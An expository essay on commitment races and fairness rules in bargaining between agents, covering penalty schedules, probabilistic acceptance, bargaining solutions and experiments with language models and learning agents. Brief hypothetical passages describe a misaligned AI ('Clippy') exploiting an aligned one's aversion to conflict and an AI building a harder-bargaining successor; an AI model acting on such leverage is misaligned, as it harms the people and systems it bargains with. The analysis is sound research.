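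One commenter on DiGiovanni's essay suggested that an agent might read the other side's code, see that it will refuse an excessive demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni agreed that this could happen, but replied that an agent with a high demand can hope the other side will react the same way and lower its own demand. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands, which makes them less risky, but objects to treating this outcome as assured.

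The reply also assumes that agents are already highly capable when they commit, but *The Commitment Races problem* warns that agents in a race may not be.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent can refuse to look at the other side's commitment until it has made its own. It can think for as long as it likes and then commit to a demand near one half, with penalties meant to keep a small overlap between the two demands from becoming a disaster. This assumes that the agent can think the problem through without accidentally forming an accurate picture of the other side.

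Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent following this plan could make an exception and yield to any opponent who committed firmly before realising that the agent would make such an exception. This would improve the agent's results against those opponents, and it would seem not to encourage others to commit, because the exception excludes anyone who committed in response to it. But if agents do make the exception, the winning move may be to commit without knowing that doing so wins, and the author conceded that the race might then return.

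## Refusing unfair demands, by degrees or with a probability

A yielding clause rewards firm demands because it gives in to them completely. An agent can remove that reward by refusing demands that would leave it with less than a fair share. To do this, it needs a fairness standard, a rule for deciding which division of the gains is fair. Suppose for now that each agent already has one. The agent must still decide how to respond to a demand that breaks the standard, because refusing outright means losing the gains from agreement.

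### The flat rule

Under the simplest fairness-conditioned policy, an agent accepts a fair share or better and refuses everything else. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a split of some money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who follows this policy and thinks an even split of 100 is fair will accept 50 and refuse 49. A proposer who knows this does best by offering 50. The policy is therefore unexploitable, and two agents with the same standard of fairness never clash.

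Refusing unfair demands causes problems when the agents have different standards of fairness. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that two agents who put the fair share of $10 at $5 and $4.99 would both end up with nothing, just as they would if they disagreed over the whole sum.

Larger disagreements seem likely. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models propose splits of sums from $10 to $10,000. The average offer ranged from 7.5% of the money, for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to 68%, for a small Llama model from Meta. A larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a human. Some of these offers probably reflect guesses about what the responder would accept rather than views about fairness. Even so, a responder who followed the flat rule and took an even split as fair would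 have rejected many of them.

Refusing is also a threat in the usual game-theoretic sense, since it hurts both sides and the responder would rather not do it. An agent that demands 60 and sincerely calls it fair is making the same kind of threat.

### Accepting less, if the other side also gets less

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for a response to unfair demands that falls between accepting them and refusing any deal. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who can read each other's code. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), which the first agent considers fair, and defecting throughout gives (8, 8), the disagreement outcome.

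Suppose the other side offers to cooperate in three of four rounds and defect in one, provided that the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the other side 14. If the agent accepts because 9 is more than the 8 it would otherwise get, it can expect the same offer from everyone who reads its code.

Suppose the other side honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting this would still reward it for having a skewed standard, since it would get 13 instead of 12. But the agent can safely accept (10, 11), which gives it 2 more than disagreement would. Both sides consider this deal unfair, but neither gains by insisting on its own standard. The other side gets 11 and could have had 12 by accepting the agent's standard, while the agent gets 10 and could have had 11 by accepting the other side's.

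Yudkowsky extends this to a descending schedule of deals. The schedule starts with the deal the agent considers fair and might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so that at each step the agent loses 2 and the other side loses 1. The other side has its own schedule, and the two work downwards until they reach a deal both will accept. If their standards of fairness are too far apart, they get the disagreement outcome.

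The penalty works only if the other side cannot avoid it by dealing with someone else. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer who refuses the fair price for paperclips gets half as many at a lower, less fair price. This does not punish a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

### Overlapping claims on a pie

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives much the same rule for dividing a pie, but describes it as punishment. If two sides each claim 51% without seeing the other's claim, each first cuts the other's share to 49%, the most its own claim leaves. Each then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

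The cuts feed on each other. From 50 each, the first cut leaves 49. Both sides are now 2 short of their claims, so each destroys 1 more, leaving 48. That makes the shortfall 3, which calls for another half point, and so on. If *x* is what each side finally keeps, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47.

Each side ends up 4 below its own claim and 2 below what the other side was willing to leave it, which is the same two-for-one trade as in Yudkowsky's schedule. If both claim *c*, each keeps 200 − 3*c*, so every point that both add to their claims reduces what each keeps by 3. Claims of 55 leave each side 35, claims of 60 leave 20, and claims of about 67 leave nothing.

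The further penalties waste far more than the first cut alone would, but they make high claims risky. Someone might claim 70 in the hope of meeting an opponent who asks for only 30. Against an opponent who claims 51, the first cut alone would leave the person claiming 70 with 49, the same as a claim of 49 would have earned, so the high claim would risk nothing. With the further penalties, that person gets 28 and the opponent gets 9. If someone who claims 49 still receives all of it, claiming 70 is better only when more than half of the people one meets ask for just 30.

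### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, proposed dropping the penalty. Each side names the division it considers fair and receives the share that the other side's division gives it. With standards of (12, 12) and (11, 13), the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). If two sides each claim 55 points of a 100-point pie, they get 45 each and waste 10 points, instead of the 30 they would waste under the two-for-one schedule.

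Neither side can gain by exaggerating here, because its claim doesn't affect its own payoff. Another commenter found that the descending schedule also leads to Armstrong's outcome if both sides keep shrinking the penalty. If each side cuts the other's share by a tenth of a point for each point it gives up, claims of 55 leave each with about 43.9.

But if agents lose nothing by exaggerating, they can also harm the other side at no loss to themselves. One reply describes "pirates", agents that choose whichever outcome is worst for others among those equally good for themselves. A pirate facing someone who believes in an even split can declare that 100–0 is fair and still get 50, while the other side gets 0. Against a schedule with the one-tenth penalty, the pirate would lose 5 points by declaring this. Armstrong also conceded that blackmail is possible if the sides negotiate beforehand, since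 a side can threaten to adopt a harsher standard at no loss to itself.

A small penalty therefore seems worthwhile unless each side has good reason to trust how the other chose its standard. It sacrifices a little when the sides honestly disagree, but it deters them from choosing a standard in bad faith.

### Fair sets

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, formalized the idea for any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome in which that player does not feel exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure keeps the outcomes that lie in all the fair sets and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them.

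This works only if the fair sets overlap. To guarantee that, Garrabrant requires each fair set to come from a response rule. For any combination of strategies, the rule gives the set of the player's own strategies that would be acceptable. At least one strategy must always be acceptable, any mixture of two acceptable strategies must also be acceptable, and the rule must satisfy a continuity condition. An outcome is in the player's fair set if the player's strategy in that outcome is an acceptable response to it. The proof then has three steps.

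1. The players' response rules combine into a single rule that meets the same conditions.
2. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some combination of strategies is an acceptable response to itself. Such combinations are exactly the outcomes that lie in every fair set, and together they form a closed and bounded set.
3. Since payoffs vary continuously, some of these outcomes are best for the first player. Among those, some are best for the second player, and so on through the list. Whatever remains at the end is Pareto optimal.

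Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 2*q* − *p*, where *p* is the player's own probability of cooperating and *q* is the other player's. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the fair sets overlap where both cooperate with the same probability. The best of these outcomes is that both always cooperate, which gives each player 1.

In the second example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player limits the other to 0.8 and lowers that limit by 0.1 for every point its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Each then gets about 0.77, the solution of *x* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *x*), and both cooperate about 77% of the time. Armstrong's rule would have given each of them 0.8.

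The theorem guarantees an outcome that no player considers exploitative, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose each player in the second example instead responded to anything short of full cooperation by always defecting. The theorem's conditions would still hold, but mutual defection would be the only outcome in both fair sets. In Garrabrant's third example, one player considers an outcome fair whenever that player cooperates. Every outcome in the overlap of the fair sets is then Pareto optimal, including one in which the other player always defects. The procedure picks among these outcomes arbitrarily, so if the players care which one it picks, they have a new bargaining problem.

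### Accepting with a probability

A descending schedule needs deals that are slightly worse for both sides, and some disputes don't offer any. Two drivers, for example, either crash or don't. In such cases the agent can instead accept an unfair deal with some probability. One commenter on the 2013 post suggested accepting the (11, 13) deal with probability 80% and otherwise taking the disagreement outcome. The other side then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the deal the agent considers fair, and the agent averages 10.4. Someone objected that this is still exploitable, because the agent does worse than under the fair deal and the other side does no worse. Accepting with a probability slightly below 80% solves that, because the other side then averages less than 12.

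To get the general formula, let *F* be what the other side would get from the fair deal, *D* what it gets if the agent accepts its demand, and *d* what it gets from disagreement. If the agent accepts with probability *a*, the demand earns *aD* + (1 − *a*)*d* on average. This is less than *F* when

*a* < (*F* − *d*) / (*D* − *d*).

When disagreement is worth 0, the limit is *F*/*D*. One comment on *Abadarian Trades* (Udell 2022) gives this version, and another quotes the example that made the rule popular, from a novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote. In the example, two players divide 12, and one demands 7 and offers 5. The responder accepts with probability just under 6/7, so the demand earns slightly less on average than the fair 6. The responder accepts a demand for 8 with a probability a little further below 6/8, so that bigger demands earn less than smaller ones.

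Proposers can use the rule too. Yudkowsky considers a responder who refuses any offer below $9 out of $10. If the proposer offers $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, the responder averages $4.50, less than the fair $5.

In the earlier game of Chicken, winning is worth 5, giving way −1 and a crash −100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each, so let 2 be the fair value. Against a driver who has committed to dare, the formula gives

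*a* < (2 + 100) / (5 + 100) = 102/105, or about 97%.

The agent yields about 34 times in 35 and crashes once. It averages −3.8, compared with −1 for a driver who always yields and −100 for one who never does. Its opponent averages slightly under 2, so the opponent gains nothing by committing to dare.

### What honest disagreement costs

Suppose two parties are dividing a pie of 100, and each thinks it deserves 55. One demands 55, leaving 45 for the other. The responder thinks the demander should get only 45, so it accepts with probability just under 45/55, or about 82%. The demander then averages just under 45 and the responder about 36.8. Nearly one negotiation in five fails, although neither side was trying to take advantage.

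The table compares the rules when both sides make the same claim. The figures ignore the small margin by which an agent stays below the limit.

| Each side claims | Flat rule | Two-for-one schedule | Armstrong's rule | Probabilistic acceptance: demander, responder | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0, 0 | 47, 47 | 49, 49 | 49, 47.1 | 96% |
| 55 | 0, 0 | 35, 35 | 45, 45 | 45, 36.8 | 82% |
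| 60 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 | 40, 40 | 40, 26.7 | 67% |

Two agents that both use probabilistic acceptance can do better if they recognise each other. The commenter who gave the formula under Udell's post suggests a joint lottery over three outcomes: one side's fair division, the other's, and no deal. If each side claims 55, a 45% chance of each division and a 10% chance of no deal gives both sides an average of 45. This matches Armstrong's outcome without anyone destroying part of a pie, and it cuts the failure rate from 18% to 10%. In practice each side would reduce the other's average payoff to slightly below 45.

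### Setting the margin

People seem to follow a harsher version of the rule. Yudkowsky cites the acceptance rates below from an experiment with $10. The last two columns show the formula's result and the proposer's average earnings for each offer.

| Offer to responder | People who accepted | Highest rate that doesn't reward the offer | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
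| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 63% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 |

Offers of $4 earned proposers almost as much as even splits, while lower offers earned them far less than was needed to discourage such offers. Participants who scored highly on a test of reflective thinking were more lenient, accepting 92% of $4 offers. This made them exploitable, since a proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 but only $4.95 by offering $5.

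Yudkowsky suggests a reason for the harshness. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 with probability 70%, so that it earns the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it with probability 90%, the offer earns more on average than the $5 from an even split. Proposers can then exploit the population as a whole, even though no rule-follower is exploitable individually, so everyone will receive unfair offers.

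The rule-followers can make up for the doves by refusing more often. If a share *y* of responders accept everything, and disagreement is worth 0, the others must keep their acceptance rate below

(*F* − *yD*) / ((1 − *y*)*D*).

When 50 is fair and doves make up 10% of the population, the limit for a demand of 60 falls only slightly, from 83% to 81%. For a demand of 90, when doves make up 40% of the population, the limit falls from 56% to 26%. If doves make up more than 5/9 of the population, demanding 90 yields more on average than demanding 50, even if everyone else always refuses it.

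A responder can't use a steeper acceptance curve to get more than a fair share either. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* proposed accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. The proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds of the $10. The responder accepts that offer only 4 times in 9 and so averages about $2.96, less than the $5 from an even split.

### When the payoffs are unknown

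The formula depends on the other side's payoffs, which the other side may misreport. Suppose a demander wants 70 when 50 is fair, and disagreement is really worth 0 to it. The responder should accept at most 71% of the time. If the demander convinces the responder that disagreement is worth -100 to it, the limit rises to 150/170, or 88%, and at that rate the demand yields about 62 on average, more than the fair 50. The demander therefore benefits from exaggerating how bad disagreement would be for it, whereas bargainers usually understate this, at least if the exaggeration doesn't also lower what the responder considers fair.

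In the discussion of Udell's post, Kokotajlo asked whether someone could exploit a gullible agent with lies of this sort. The reply was that any method that always reaches a Pareto-optimal deal has the same weakness, and that money is often a good enough stand-in for what people want. Kokotajlo compared this to a legal system that solves every problem except abuse by those in power. He worried less about AI systems that can read each other's minds and histories. Even then, an AI might build a successor whose preferences make it a tougher bargainer, and the other side would have to bargain with the successor as if it were the original.

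An agent that is unsure of the other side's payoffs can use the least favourable ones it considers plausible. In the example, an agent that can't tell whether disagreement is worth 0 or −100 to the demander would accept 71% of the time. If the true figure is −100, it refuses more than twice as often as it needs to. If the agent has no idea of the other side's payoffs, only outright refusal, as under the flat rule, is sure not to reward the demand.

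### Dice that nobody sees

A probabilistic commitment is hard to check because an observer sees only one acceptance or refusal, and either is consistent with almost any probability. The agent also has a motive to cheat. If the random draw comes up "refuse", the agent would do better by accepting, and it can pretend that the draw came up "accept".

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, before a performance review, gave a manager a list of the probabilities of staying at the company: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% after being placed on an improvement plan. The author was rated average and rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The manager never saw the roll. The author had offered to generate it from a hashed seed, which means publishing a scrambled version of a secret number beforehand and revealing the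 number later, but the company didn't think this was necessary. In a stricter scheme, both sides would contribute secret numbers so that neither could choose the result.

One commenter raised a harder case, in which the other side replies that it locked in its own demand before it heard about the dice. The agent must then decide whether to roll at all. The rule deters others only if the answer is yes, so it needs something that binds the agent to the result, such as a program that acts on the roll automatically. (Whether to make an exception for a demander who could not have done otherwise is a separate problem.)

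Language models have a more basic difficulty with choosing an action at a given probability. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), a model worked out in all 100 runs of one problem that it should choose option A with probability 40%. But when five models were tested on their actual choices, they almost never chose A. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) likewise finds that models given a set of probabilities usually pick the likelier action.

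A model that always picks the likelier action would defeat the purpose of probabilistic acceptance. When 50 is fair and disagreement is worth 0, the formula gives a probability of acceptance above one half for every demand below 100, so such a model would accept nearly all of these demands every time, like an agent that always yields. *Do Language Models Mix?* reports that an external source of random numbers largely fixes the problem, and that every model in the study followed prescribed probabilities closely when it had one. But some models declined to use it as their own prize grew, so a designer would do better to build the randomiser into the commitment than to make it optional.

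### When conflict is a catastrophe, or hardly a cost

A 3% chance of conflict may be tolerable when the conflict is a car crash but not when it is a war. The formula partly adjusts for this. If each driver in Chicken loses 10,000 points in a crash instead of 100, the agent needs to refuse only about once in 3,300 times, and this policy still loses it about 3 points on average. The expected loss stays close to the amount by which the demand exceeds the fair value, no matter how bad the conflict is, as long as it is equally bad for both sides.

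This is only partly reassuring. The calculation leaves out everyone else a war would harm. Small risks also add up. An agent that meets 35 committed drivers and refuses each with probability 1/35 has a 64% chance of at least one crash. A demander who ignores a risk of one in 3,300 will also treat the agent as one that always yields.

The agent does much worse under the rule when the demander minds conflict less than the agent does. Suppose the demander loses only 5 in a crash while the agent still loses 100, and the fair value remains 2. The acceptance limit falls from 97% to (2 + 5)/(5 + 5), or 70%, and the agent's average payoff falls from −3.8 to −30.7. If the demander would get 2 or more from a crash, even certain refusal would not deter it.

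In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni uses "Fair Policy" for rules that refuse demands in proportion to their unfairness, and argues that they solve bargaining only if nearly everyone adopts them or the other side adapts its demand to them. A demander who committed without considering the other side's policy has neither adopted such a rule nor adapted to one. Refusals then take away the demander's gain but come too late to change its demand, and the refusing agent also loses from the conflict. DiGiovanni lists "just train the Fair Policy with no other robustness measures" among the probably bad decisions about early advanced AIs.

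An agent may also decline to take part in the descending schedule. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, and a misaligned one, Clippy, which doesn't mind conflict much and is confident that Friendly will back down. Suppose, for example, that Clippy can demand 80 of a pie of 100, thinks Friendly is 90% likely to yield, and values conflict at 20. Refusing the schedule then has an expected value of 74 for Clippy, more than it could get from any schedule that starts near an even split.

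Clippy also has a subtler reason to stay out. If it joins, Friendly knows that the worst conflict has been ruled out and may therefore claim more than it otherwise would. Friendly could promise not to, but to check this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have claimed if Clippy had stayed out. DiGiovanni expects this to be harder than verifying most other commitments, because it concerns a decision that Friendly never makes.

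## Whether fairness rules turn into a race over the fairness standard

A fairness-conditioned policy needs a fairness standard, and the commitment race may continue with standards in place of demands. An agent that sincerely believes its fair share of 100 is 60, and refuses anything less, acts just like an agent that has committed to demand 60. Each side could therefore gain by committing to a standard that favours it before it learns what the other side considers fair. A rule for choosing between standards might help, but each side would then want to commit early to a rule that favours it, and this regress has no obvious end.

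The argument needs four premises:

1. Several standards can pass as fair, and they recommend different divisions.
2. Agents tend to hold the standards that favour them.
3. Holding a favourable standard pays.
4. No procedure that both sides accept picks out one standard.

### One tariff, several fair answers

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) compares the main fairness standards using one negotiation. The European Union and a country that wants to join are negotiating the tariff the country will charge on EU goods, *t*, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one version, a deal is worth 1 − *t* to the EU and √*t* to the country, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The square root makes the country risk-averse, in that it values a guaranteed tariff of 0.25 as much as a coin toss between 0 and 1.

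A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an outcome for every problem of this kind. Three of them are especially well known:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. Here (1 − *t*)√*t* is largest when *t* is 1/3.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both could hope for 1, so 1 − *t* must equal √*t*, and *t* is about 0.38.
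- The equal-gains solution, which economists usually call egalitarian, gives both sides the same gain. That also makes *t* about 0.38.

The last two agree only because of the scale used here for the EU's utility. A utility function represents an agent's preferences, including its preferences between gambles, and multiplying it by 2 changes none of them. The functions 1 − *t* and 2(1 − *t*) therefore represent the same EU preferences. The table shows the tariff under each solution as the multiplier grows.

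| Solution | EU's utility 1 − *t* | 2(1 − *t*) | 10(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Equal gains | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

With a multiplier of 2, the three solutions all give different outcomes. Equalizing gains requires deciding how many units of the EU's utility match one unit of the country's, and preferences alone don't determine that. Yudkowsky left this problem open in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. One commenter noted that people manage because they resemble one another and can use money as a rough common scale, though a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. Two AI systems with very different goals may lack even a rough common scale.

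The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid the problem of scale, but they follow different principles. Under the Nash solution, removing options that were not chosen never changes the outcome. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, new options never make a side worse off if they leave the best outcome the other side could get unchanged. Each solution violates the other's principle, so the EU can defend a tariff of 0.33 and the country one of 0.38 with equally respectable arguments. Peitler (2023) argues that neither solution is rational and defends a relative utilitarian one, which rescales each side's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum. Here it gives a tariff of 0.25, which suits the EU even better.

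The first premise therefore holds, but the scale-free standards narrow the dispute. The three above all give results between 0.25 and 0.38, while bare demands could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both sides valued the tariff linearly, as in the pie game, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would both give 0.5.

Two sides that agree on a standard can still dispute its inputs. Under the Nash solution, the country could raise the tariff from 0.33 to 0.5 by pretending not to mind risk. However, Kıbrıs reports that when two sides divide a single good and can misstate only how much they dislike risk, each does best by claiming to dislike it as little as possible, and they end up with equal shares.

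### A standard that ignores threats

All these solutions measure gains relative to the disagreement outcome, so a side may try to make disagreement worse for the other. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, proposed in 2022, is meant to remove the incentive to do this.

Suppose that Bob can run his workshop in three ways, and his neighbour Alice can influence his choice only by paying him. His favourite way is worth 40 to him and 10 to her. A quiet way is worth 20 to him and 60 to her, which is the highest total. A spiteful way is worth 30 to him and −100 to her. If Bob threatens to choose the spiteful way and the two split the gains from avoiding it equally, each gains 75, so Bob ends up with 105 and Alice with −25. Under the ROSE value, Bob works quietly and Alice pays him 20, which leaves each with 40. Bob could have had 40 by choosing his favourite way, so his ability to be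 spiteful earns him nothing.

When both players can act, the ROSE value averages what each player gets when moving first and when moving second. The first mover gets the most it could get by giving the other just enough to cooperate, and the second mover gets the rest of the highest possible total utility. Neither amount changes if one player gains a button that destroys the other's utility without reducing its own.

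But some threats still work. If the spiteful way were worth 50 to Bob, he would get 50, since he would choose it if left alone. Threats that depend on what the other side does can also work. And when the players can't compensate each other with money, several outcomes may qualify as ROSE values, so they must bargain again over which to pick. Further rounds should shrink the amount in dispute, but a stubborn player can hold out in any of them. The ROSE value gives agents less reason to build weapons to bargain with, but it also gives them one more fairness standard to disagree about.

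### Convenient standards, sincerely held

Agents can adopt a biased standard without meaning to. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants played the motorcyclist and the driver in pairs, read the same evidence, and tried to settle for real money. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and named a settlement they thought a neutral party would consider fair. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher than those playing the driver and named fair settlements about $17,700 higher.

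The other side never saw these answers, so they weren't bargaining tactics. The bias also seems to cause conflict. In a follow-up, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Warning participants about the bias didn't help, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did.

Committing early to a fairness standard could make the standard fairer, because an agent that doesn't yet know which side it will be on can't favour itself. This complicates the regress argument, in which early commitment is the danger. But the benefit lasts only while the agent can't predict its position. A large company that expects to be the less risk-averse party in nearly every negotiation can tell years ahead that the Nash solution will suit it.

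### What a skewed standard earns

Whether an agent gains from a favourable standard depends on how others respond to it. Under the two-for-one penalty schedule, an agent gives up 2 points to take 1 from an opponent whose claim it considers excessive. If two agents both follow this schedule and one claims 50 while the other claims 55, the first ends up with 40 and the second with 45. Against a fixed opponent who claims half, raising a claim from 50 to 55 therefore lowers an agent's result from 50 to 45, so the third premise fails.

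The schedule can't distinguish the skewed standard from the other one. The table shows what an agent gets from different claims when its opponent won't change its position.

| Own claim | Opponent fixed at 50 | Opponent fixed at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 55 | 45 | 35 |

The best claim against an opponent fixed at 55 is 45. The penalty that discourages an agent from exaggerating therefore also pushes a fair-minded agent to accept an opponent's exaggeration, if the opponent's claim is fixed and the fair-minded agent can still change its own. An agent that expects others to adapt can gain 5 points by fixing a claim of 55 before they fix theirs. So the third premise holds only against opponents who can still adapt, and agents end up competing over who adapts to whom.

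Whether an agent benefits from exaggerating its fairness standard depends on how many of its opponents are adaptable, meaning that they accept whatever the other side's standard leaves them. Suppose everyone else holds to 50. With the two-for-one schedule, claiming 55 gains 5 points against adaptable opponents and loses 5 against the rest, so it is worthwhile only if more than half are adaptable. With a penalty of a tenth of a point for each point given up, the loss is only about 0.6, and 10% is enough. With no penalty, the agent loses nothing by exaggerating, so a single adaptable opponent is enough. Yudkowsky makes this last point in the discussion under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* and adds that if agents all skew their standards in response, they destroy a great deal of value when they meet each other.

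Heavy penalties are therefore a better deterrent, but agents can compete over them too. Suppose two agents each claim 55 and use the one-tenth penalty, so that each keeps 43.9. If one switches to the two-for-one schedule, its own share falls to 43.4, while the other's falls to 39.2. The switch hurts the other side much more than the agent that makes it, but it benefits that agent only if the other side sees it and lowers its claim. An agent that wants its own standard to prevail will thus want a reputation for harshness before the other side acquires one.

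### Revising a standard after many refusals

An agent that meets constant refusals may suspect that its standard is unusual. Suppose it claims 50 where most others claim 55. Under the two-for-one schedule it gets 40 each time and could get 45 by giving way. If it revises its standard whenever refusals cause large losses, others can shift the standard by refusing, but if it never revises, it may keep losing because of an honest mistake.

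In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter described agents that revise their standards only in their own favour. Nobody can exploit their willingness to revise, but a population of them would drift towards larger claims and more frequent conflict. It might be safer to revise only in response to evidence that opponents have no motive to distort. For example, a seller learns little about fairness when buyers call the price too high, but learns more if those buyers ask for less when they are selling, or if people with no stake in the sale also think the price is too high.

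### Games for choosing a standard

Perhaps the two sides could settle on a standard by playing another game. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Van Damme (1986) analysed a game in which both sides simultaneously name a bargaining solution. Each solution must be Pareto optimal, treat the sides symmetrically, not depend on the scale of utilities, and never leave a side worse off because its opponent becomes more risk-averse. If the two solutions recommend different outcomes, the game rules out any outcome that gives a side more than the solution it named would give it. The game then applies both solutions to the remaining outcomes and repeats the process.

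In the tariff example, suppose the EU names the Nash solution and the country names Kalai–Smorodinsky.

1. The Nash solution recommends a tariff of 0.333 and Kalai–Smorodinsky recommends 0.382. The game rules out tariffs below the first and above the second.
2. The Nash solution still recommends 0.333, because removing other options doesn't affect it. The country's best hope has shrunk more than the EU's, so Kalai–Smorodinsky now recommends only 0.356.
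3. After another cut it recommends 0.344, and further cuts bring it as close to 0.333 as one likes.

The Nash solution prevails because the division it recommends stays the same while the competing solution's division adjusts. Van Damme proved that it is the only permitted solution that is an equilibrium choice for both sides in every bargaining problem.

If both sides accepted this game, the fourth premise would be false and the regress would stop. But other games favour other standards. In 1988 Chun altered the procedure so that Kalai–Smorodinsky wins, according to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003). Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, altered Chun's version so that equal gains wins. Van Damme's and Chun's versions can also leave some of the gains unused. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*,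 fixed this in van Damme's version without changing the winner, and the 2003 paper did the same for Chun's.

Later designs still produce different solutions. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, drops the restrictions on which solutions players may name, allows any number of players, and again arrives at the Nash solution. In a game by Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), the result is the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims and Kalai–Smorodinsky if they can revise them freely. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, have players take turns proposing sets of options for the other to choose from, which leads to another compromise. A side that understands these results can choose its standard by choosing the game, so the dispute over standards becomes a dispute over which game to play, unless something outside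 the bargain, such as a court or an established custom, sets the procedure.

### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied what happens when developers train agents separately and give them different standards. They define "normative disagreement" as disagreement over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. Maximising the total payoff favours both choosing B, helping the worse-off player favours both choosing S, and maximising the product of the payoffs favours a coin toss between those two outcomes, which gives the players an average of 3 and 1.5.

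The researchers trained agents with two learning methods and then paired agents that had never met. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, these pairs generally cooperated. In the games with several defensible outcomes, cooperation fell slightly between agents that pursued the same standard and sharply between those with different ones. In one of these games, agents based on tit for tat also punished partners for pursuing a different standard, as if they had cheated.

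Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. The agent switches standards when it detects that its partner is following a different one, and it punishes only real defection. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts two standards always ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability.

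With the payoffs above, suppose a rigid first player accepts only B, a rigid second player accepts only S, and flexible players accept either. Suppose also that two flexible players average 3 and 1.5. If *q* is the chance that the other side is flexible, the first player expects 4*q* from being rigid and 2(1 − *q*) + 3*q* from being flexible. Being rigid is better when *q* is above 2/3, and the second player's threshold is the same. If two developers each expect the other's agent to be flexible, both will deploy rigid agents, which will get nothing.

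These experiments used small games in which each agent knew the other's payoffs. The researchers wrote the list of standards by hand. Current AI systems could discuss principles before they bargain, which Stastny and colleagues suggested as future work. Discussion would help agents that disagree by accident more than agents that gain from disagreeing.

### What a fairness policy has to assume

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a fairness policy settles bargaining only if nearly everyone adopts it or the other side adapts its demand to it. This would be true even if the regress stopped and all agents that wanted a symmetric solution (one that treats the two sides alike) agreed on which one.

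The first condition may fail when agents must commit before they communicate, since they may not reason alike. Under the second, an agent with a fairness policy refuses to adjust its standard to the other side's demand, because adjusting would make it exploitable, but it counts on the other side to adjust. The other side may be refusing for the same reason.

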